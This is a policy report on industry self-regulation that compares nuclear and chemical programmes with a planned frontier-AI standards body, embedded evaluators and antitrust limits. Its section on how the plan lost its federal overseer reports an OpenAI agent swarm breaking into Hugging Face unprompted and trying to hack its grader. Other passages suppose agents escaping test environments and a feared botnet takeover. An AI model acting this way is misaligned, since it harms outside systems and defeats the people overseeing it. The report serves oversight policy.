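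The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, made the operators of similar reactors shut them down for changes and stopped issuing new operating licences for a time. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains the industry's response by the danger that an operator could run its own plant perfectly and still lose its business because of an accident at someone else's.

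The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists the four themes under which Rees grouped the main lessons of the official inquiry: management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. The missed warning from Davis-Besse shows why learning from experience was on the list. INPO now collects fault reports from every plant and sends the lessons to the others.

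INPO also inspects its members' plants about every two years. A team of its staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant, where they watch operators handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The visiting engineers know the work well enough to notice when a crew is skipping steps, and they can take good ideas back to their own companies.

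INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the companies at a yearly meeting but does not publish them. An executive whose plant has a 4 has to face peers whose businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. Secrecy probably makes plant workers more candid with inspectors, but it also keeps nearby residents from learning that a plant has a poor rating.

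The ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money even if no regulator sees it.

The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, makes nuclear plant operators share liability for harm to the public. If the damages from an accident exceed the operator's own insurance, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. A company with four reactors could owe about $632 million for an accident at another company's plant.

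Embarrassment in front of colleagues hasn't always been enough to make a plant improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the plant's owner, and the company's two top executives soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC did its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

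The industry's record improved. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000, mainly because they spent less time shut down. None has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But the NRC was also tightening its rules in those years, and stronger companies were taking over weak plants. All the operators joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare them with. INPO's inspections also missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, as did the NRC. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor.

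### Responsible Care and adverse selection

The chemical industry faced a similar loss of trust after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in 1989. It required its members to take part, but a company could avoid the programme by staying out of the association.

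The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the forms. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

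A programme like this can suffer from adverse selection, attracting the least suitable members because outsiders can't tell them from the others. Suppose joining costs $2 million a year in fees and paperwork, and the programme's reputation protects members from lawsuits and inspections. That protection saves a clean company only $1 million, because it has few such problems, but saves a dirty company $5 million, so only the dirty company joins.

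A strict standard would change who joins. If members also had to meet an emissions limit, the dirty company might need to spend another $4 million to comply. It would then lose $1 million by joining, so it would stay out. Membership would become a sign of a clean company, and if that raised the value of membership to $3 million, the clean company would join. But the dirty company would keep polluting unless someone required it both to join and to meet the limit.

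King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to belong to the programme, as adverse selection predicts. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong. Careful reporting could explain part of the pollution finding, because a member that measured its emissions more fully would appear to pollute more. They also found no sign that the membership was getting worse over time.

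### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and product. A small paint factory that emitted 20 per cent more than expected would count as dirty, even if a large pesticide factory emitted ten times as much.

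By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at changes within the same company, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. The researchers were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

Total emissions, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period, but members don't deserve most of the credit. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it.

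*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution from the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset almost four years of average reductions.

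The main difficulty in measuring the programme's effect was that companies chose whether to join. If they joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, a simple comparison of members and non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates one solution with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to membership. The method would fail if Dow also used the New Jersey plant's new equipment in Louisiana, so the researchers ran statistical checks for such effects.

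The draft also reports that members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent for non-members. The members' advantage disappeared when the researchers compared similar plants. Most of the draft's estimates showed no average effect, and several showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee. The harm may therefore be smaller than the published 15.9 per cent, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

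The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The members' own interests may explain why the two results differ. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, so the company gains by copying a better safety procedure. Routine pollution harms the neighbours more than the company. Sharing good practice can be enough to prevent explosions, but a company needs some outside pressure to pay for reducing pollution.

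### What certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification. It launched the system in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

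Certification had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change in members' emissions relative to other plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

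This is probably largely because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, not whether its emissions were low. A company could set a goal of cutting emissions by 1 per cent, record its progress and keep its certificate. An auditor of AI developers could make the same mistake by confirming that a company had a written testing procedure without checking whether its models were safe.

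### Conditions that separate the three

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Required by law | All operators belong, and their insurer requires it | Voluntary |
| **Inspection** | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Self-assessment |
| **Strongest sanction** | Expulsion from the business | Loss of insurance, or a report to the NRC | Loss of membership, never used |
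| **Cost of one member's failure to the others** | Usually small | Very large | Damage to the industry's reputation |
| **Public authority behind it** | SEC | NRC | None that enforced the codes |

Compulsory membership prevents the adverse selection that weakened Responsible Care and stops firms from leaving when the rules become expensive to follow. A law makes membership compulsory for FINRA, and an insurer does so for INPO. A private body without such backing, such as the authority modelled on FINRA that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning, can't make a reluctant rival join.

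Inspection and sanctions depend on each other. FINRA's examiners would achieve little if a dishonest broker could ignore them, and the chemical association's power to expel members was of little use while members assessed their own compliance. The Frontier Model Forum states no penalty for failing to meet its membership criteria, so in this respect it is closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA.

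Shared liability gives members a reason to care about each other's conduct, but it doesn't make them pay for improvements. Suppose a $1 million repair at one plant would cut its chance of an accident that year from 2 to 1 per cent, and an accident would cost each of 40 companies $50 million. The repair is worth $500,000 to each company, so none would pay for it alone, although it is worth $20 million to all 40 together. They need a body that can collect the money or make the plant's owner do the work. Responsible Care's members shared a reputation too, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the problems that such a shared interest leaves unsolved.

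A public authority can act when a member ignores its peers, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may need to impose the sanctions, because a trade association's members could use penalties to harm their rivals, and competition law limits how they may punish each other. King's later work, as the Tuck School describes it, finds that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or the power of campaign groups, and often have third parties check compliance.

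These are only three cases, and they differ in other ways that may matter just as much. King and Lenox note that INPO covered fewer companies than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition among INPO's members. In 1979, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so one company's engineers could show another's how to keep a valve from sticking without losing customers to it. AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers. If one shared a better way to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers, its rivals could use the method to make their own agents easier to sell.

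## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a self-regulatory organisation for developers of frontier models, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Their model is FINRA, which is backed by federal law, but SAFA would start without such backing. The Information reported on 24 September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. It was still a plan in early December, and none of the three companies is known to have announced a launch.

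### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google's AI work. He gave up that role in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a federally overseen standards body funded mostly by industry. The body would need a large budget to hire leading engineers and pay for the computing time that large tests require. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

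A new model would go through these steps:

1. The model's scores on a set of benchmarks determine whether it counts as a frontier model. Its country of origin doesn't matter, and neither does whether it is open or closed.
2. The developer shares a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and looks for signs that it deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
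4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities that come to light.

At first, developers would voluntarily hand over their models for testing up to thirty days before launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model a week before launch would still be taking part. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market.

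Hassabis wants the body to update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and to replace those that have become too easy. Developers would help write the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Frequent test updates would lead developers to rush to submit models just before each change. Suppose the body introduces a harder cyber test on 1 April. A model submitted on 25 March would take the old test and a rival submitted on 5 April would take the new one, even though both go on sale in the same month. The body could avoid this by retesting recent models whenever it changes a test.

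The benchmark thresholds would also need an agreed harness. If the threshold were 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have counted as a frontier model with OpenAI's preferred harness but not with the standard one. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which would encourage developers to seek it. That may be true while the tests are voluntary, but once a failed test can keep a model off the market, a developer whose model is close to the threshold has a reason to score just below it.

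The proposal also allows the body to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation becomes serious enough. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that, or how anyone would check that every developer had slowed down.

### Amodei's preference for a federal agency

Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks of one another. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three wanted outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards. They disagreed on how much power the federal government should have.

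On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government agencies, or outside organisations approved by the government, would test and audit frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release and stop the developer from training it or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

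The two plans would start checking a model at different times. Suppose a developer begins training a model in January, lets its own staff use it from April and releases it in July. The body Hassabis proposes would first see the model in June. The law Amodei proposes would require risk assessments in January, in April and before the release. The earlier checks matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

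A federal agency might be too slow for this work. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a similar complaint about politics in general, likening political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A private body could probably replace an outdated test sooner, but one that copied FINRA closely would have the same delay, because FINRA's rules need federal approval.

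An agency could also use its power arbitrarily. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group campaigning for federal standards, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, developers have a commercial reason to want published standards, since a company that fails a published test knows what to fix.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

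The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support within the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since officials could have been responding to the two executives. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

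Meanwhile, a security failure had made common rules look more urgent. In July, during an OpenAI security test, a swarm of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to attack it. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

The three companies were already discussing a standards body when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire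 internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

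OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

By then, a working group was discussing who might lead SAFA. Its candidates for chief executive, chair and similar posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group had not formally approached every candidate, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

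It would be hard to find expert scientific advisers with no stake in the outcome. One possible adviser was Beth Barnes, who runs METR, which evaluates frontier models. If she took the post and METR kept auditing developers, SAFA would be judging the qualifications of its own adviser's organisation. Another was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre.

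### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator reports incidents, checks whether the developer keeps its safety promises, and helps assess both how it trains its models and the finished product. Banks already have a similar arrangement with government supervisors, which Amodei cites as a precedent.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators could enter the company's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They could publish their findings without the company's approval, subject only to limited restrictions to protect confidential information and security.

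If an agent escapes from its test environment and engineers close the gap the next day, a tester who receives the finished model weeks before its release may never learn about the escape. An embedded evaluator could read the incident record that week and check whether the engineers had fixed the cause or only blocked that one route. But evaluators who work beside the same engineers for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them, so a developer should probably not be able to choose which evaluators stay.

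Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the September essay and had begun working with them by the end of November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised on the same day as Amodei that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei would probably see Altman's promise as an example of what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he claims those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Altman's promise is consistent with this, but OpenAI was also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, which could explain the promise just as well. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages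 its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before developers deploy them. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run the tests itself. It could stay small by writing only the procedure and leaving the testing to organisations such as METR. If it ran the tests, it would need the engineers and computing power that Hassabis described, and it would hold unreleased models from several rival developers at once.

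SAFA would set rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. These rules would have to define an incident. If an AI agent scans a hospital's network for weaknesses but doesn't get in, one company might report it as an attempted attack and another might record it as a failed test. Anyone who compared the number of reports would then think the company that reported more openly was more dangerous.

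SAFA would decide who is competent and independent enough to audit a developer. It is hard for auditors to be independent when the developer chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

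In November, a panel of experts advised California to license auditors and consider having state officials assign them to companies. SAFA could also assign auditors, but it would depend on the same companies for funding. An auditor that gave OpenAI a bad report would no longer risk losing OpenAI as a client, but it might still fear that SAFA, which OpenAI would help fund, would revoke its certificate. FINRA faces a similar conflict, but the SEC supervises it.

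SAFA would specify how developers carry out the safety commitments they have already made. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks, including Meta, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia as well as SAFA's three founders, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the policies of five leading developers had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

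The promise of embedded evaluators shows what this work would involve. Two companies could both claim to offer "employee-like access" even if one let evaluators read its engineers' messages and the other gave them only a desk and a weekly briefing. To let an auditor check the promise, a standard could require access to all incident records within 24 hours, a minimum number of evaluators and a written reason for every document the company withheld.

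### What the founders have not settled

The three companies have not decided who may join or on what terms. SAFA's own benchmarks would determine which models need evaluation. The first round will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough, according to 李.

Open models would need different rules. If SAFA required developers to fix a critical vulnerability within seven days, OpenAI could change the model on its own servers, and every ChatGPT user would receive the fix. A developer that had published its model could release a corrected version but couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded, so it would need stricter testing before release and a different duty afterwards. If no open-model developer helps write the standard, its drafters might overlook this difference or have little reason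 to accommodate it.

Stan reports that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers. They could still give SAFA some by contract, with each member agreeing in advance to pay a penalty for releasing a model without testing it. If a company would earn an extra $10 million a day by launching 30 days early, a penalty slightly above $300 million should be enough to deter the early launch, because everyone would see it.

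Breaches that are harder to detect would be harder to deter. A company could submit one version of its model and release a more capable one a month later. If SAFA discovered only a quarter of such substitutions, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to remove the same profit. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and a member could leave before its next launch. FINRA's members can't leave without giving up their business with the public.

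SAFA's founders belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which already publishes advice on evaluations and safeguards and has written a scale for rating jailbreaks. SAFA would have stronger powers than the Forum and might take part in testing. The founders could avoid writing two sets of rules if the Forum continued its research and private warnings while SAFA made the Forum's advice binding. But Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also belong to the Forum, and they may not want the three founders to turn the members' shared advice into obligations.

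SAFA's work would overlap with the government's in testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models. Some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI lacks the resources for the increasingly complex tests these models need, and want to add to the tests it runs. They have not agreed on how to divide the work.

If both bodies tested the same ability under different conditions, a developer could quote whichever result made its model look safer. One sensible arrangement would be for CAISI to run the tests that require classified information and for both bodies to use the same procedure for the rest.

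### The White House accord and the Paris call

Developers have made two other sets of promises while SAFA's founders work out its design. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House to strengthen internal oversight of their models. On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA (2026) lists SpaceX, not xAI, among the companies at the meeting, probably because SpaceX owns xAI.

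By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in Sputnik International's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

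These standards are internal, so the six companies could write six different ones by the end of January. SAFA will not be ready much earlier than that, if it launches at all. If it published a common standard in June, each member might have to rewrite controls that were only five months old. The companies could avoid some of this rework by sharing their drafts now, as far as competition law allows.

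The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed it, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, and to develop and follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

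| | SAFA | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in early December 2026** | Planned | Signed 29 September | Announced in November, open to new signatories |
| **Companies** | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Nvidia | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere |
| **Governments** | None | United States | Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, Netherlands |
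| **Main content** | Common rules on testing, incidents and auditors | Internal controls, an outside auditor, review by a board committee | Independent testing, disclosure, early warnings, shutdown of failing systems |
| **Enforcement** | Not settled | Voluntary | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic take part in all three. They could simplify their work by having one auditor collect evidence for every promise. For instance, a single record of how quickly the company can shut down a model could serve the Paris call, the accord and any later SAFA standard. No body is responsible for arranging this across all the companies.

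A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the approach, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about AI by creating another institution. The criticism has some merit. On 4 December, the day after officials set the accord's dates, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were at Buckingham Palace for the launch of another set of AI principles. But the accord at least has dates, and by early January outsiders should be able to find out which companies have hired an auditor.

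### The capture objection

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He didn't object to safety rules themselves, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere's later support for the Paris call is consistent with this, since that document calls for common technical standards but doesn't leave the three largest developers to write them alone.

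David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a related charge in October 2025, before SAFA's founders had a plan. He accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve a company or industry instead of the public.

Rules can protect large companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose testing, audits and reports cost $20 million for each new model. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. If both instead paid 0.2 per cent of their revenue into a common fund, the fund would cover these costs for both models, and the smaller company would pay only $400,000. FINRA already bases part of its fees on revenue, and SAFA could do the same.

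Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law that exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Hassabis would instead exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. A company below that revenue threshold with a frontier model would therefore escape the Californian law's main duties but not Hassabis's tests. Testing such a company makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its developer. But a newcomer would first face the full cost just as it began to compete with the founders.

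Hassabis also proposed a board with independent experts and open-source representatives, and a frontier label that any organisation could earn. These are reasonable answers to Gomez, but Hassabis's proposal included federal oversight. SAFA's founders have dropped that oversight and have not said whether they will keep the board seats for outsiders. They could weaken the cartel charge by giving companies such as Cohere a vote on the first standards and publishing the reasons for each rule. Until they take steps like these, Gomez's objection is stronger against SAFA than it was against the July essay.

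Zuckerberg and Huang both publicly questioned the need for more AI regulation, and Huang called the warnings about AI destroying humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Yet Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They may find the accord easier to accept than SAFA because each company writes its own controls under the accord, whereas Meta's closest rivals would write SAFA's rules.

Amodei responds to companies that prefer voluntary measures by arguing that only a law will make everyone comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He has also tried to avoid some features of a captured regulator. He wants federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could go further in many areas, and he wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A developer that wanted regulation only to protect itself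 would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei's November essay went beyond testing. He wants a developer to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. The aim is to give people time to study each model before it helps build its successor. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of any model that had reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

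Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use. Suppose a developer finishes a much better model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. A 14-day wait would cut the time available for that work by about 12 per cent, to 106 days, while a 90-day wait would cut it by 75 per cent, to 30 days. Anthropic's trial can show whether such a rule is workable, but it slows the company much less than the law Amodei recommends would.

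Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

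Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. When developers are this close, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence can become. They argued that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

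Such an agreement would need a way to measure the steps. Suppose the limit is a model that can do in one day what takes a team of scientists a year. A model might do this in mathematics but fail at running a laboratory, and developers would disagree about whether it had reached the limit. The measure would also have to work before release, and preferably during training, when the developer can still stop. SAFA could develop such a measure, but it couldn't make Meta or xAI observe the limit.

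Congress could give SAFA the compulsory membership and federal supervisor that FINRA has. It might instead give the work to a government agency, as Amodei would prefer, and leave SAFA with little to do beyond advising its members. Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times.

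## Competition law and agreements among AI developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a contract agreeing not to release any model until it passes shared tests. This might make the models safer, but it might also be illegal, because American law limits the agreements competitors can make about their products. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would probably depend on such contracts.

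### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American law on agreements between competitors. Section 1 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would ban most business contracts. Even a five-year lease on a data centre restrains trade, since it stops the owner from renting the building to anyone else.

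Section 1 covers agreements, not decisions a firm makes alone. A developer can delay its next model by six weeks for any reason, but the same delay may break the law if the developer and a rival promise each other to wait.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the parties' reasons. In a guide to agreements on slowing AI development, the law firm Holland & Knight puts price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions in this category. If two developers agreed to charge at least $20 a month for their chatbots, they would lose in court even if $20 was a fair price.

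Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Imagine that several developers set up a joint laboratory to test for biological dangers, and each promises to give it every new model two weeks before release. If a customer sued, the case would go through three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The customer must show that the two-week rule substantially harms competition, for example by delaying better products.
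2. The developers must then show that the rule also helps competition, perhaps because buyers can compare the safety of rival models.
3. The customer can still win by showing that a lighter rule, such as three days' access, would bring the same benefit.

The developers would have a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason because the delay serves a real joint project, which makes it an ancillary restraint. An agreement to delay releases without any joint work is a naked restraint, and if it limits output, courts usually hold it illegal without weighing its benefits.

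Customers who win an antitrust suit can claim three times their loss. If an illegal delay made a subscription worth $5 less a month to 10 million people for three months, their loss would be $150 million and the award $450 million. They could collect all of it from one participant in the agreement, which would have no right to make the others pay a share. The government can also prosecute serious cartels, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive.

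### Partial protection for joint research and standards

Congress worried that these penalties would discourage useful joint research, so in 1984 it passed the law now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures that the Act covers. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who sues them can recover only the actual loss, which would be $150 million in the example. The Act doesn't cover partners who swap prices, costs or marketing plans that the research doesn't require.

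The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended this protection to bodies that write voluntary standards. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process, and it must make decisions by consensus. Three developers writing rules for an industry would struggle to meet those requirements. SAFA would have a better chance if it gave customers, smaller developers and independent experts real influence over its decisions.

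Even then, the 2004 law protects the standards body but not the competitors whose staff write the standards. If a court found that a SAFA standard broke antitrust law, SAFA might owe only actual damages, while Google could still owe triple damages. Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial. It would probably be weakest for an agreement to slow AI development, which is hard to present as research or standard-setting.

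### Four cases about safety and clean air

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer, so a city that wanted a bridge couldn't compare quotes from different firms. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It accepted that poor engineering could be dangerous, but held that the rule of reason doesn't let firms argue that competition itself is harmful, and that Congress would have to set any limits on competition in dangerous products.

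This is the most difficult precedent for AI developers, because their best argument for a slowdown is that competition makes them careless. The decision doesn't forbid all professional safety rules. For instance, the Court left room for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, since such a rule could help buyers compare honest ones.

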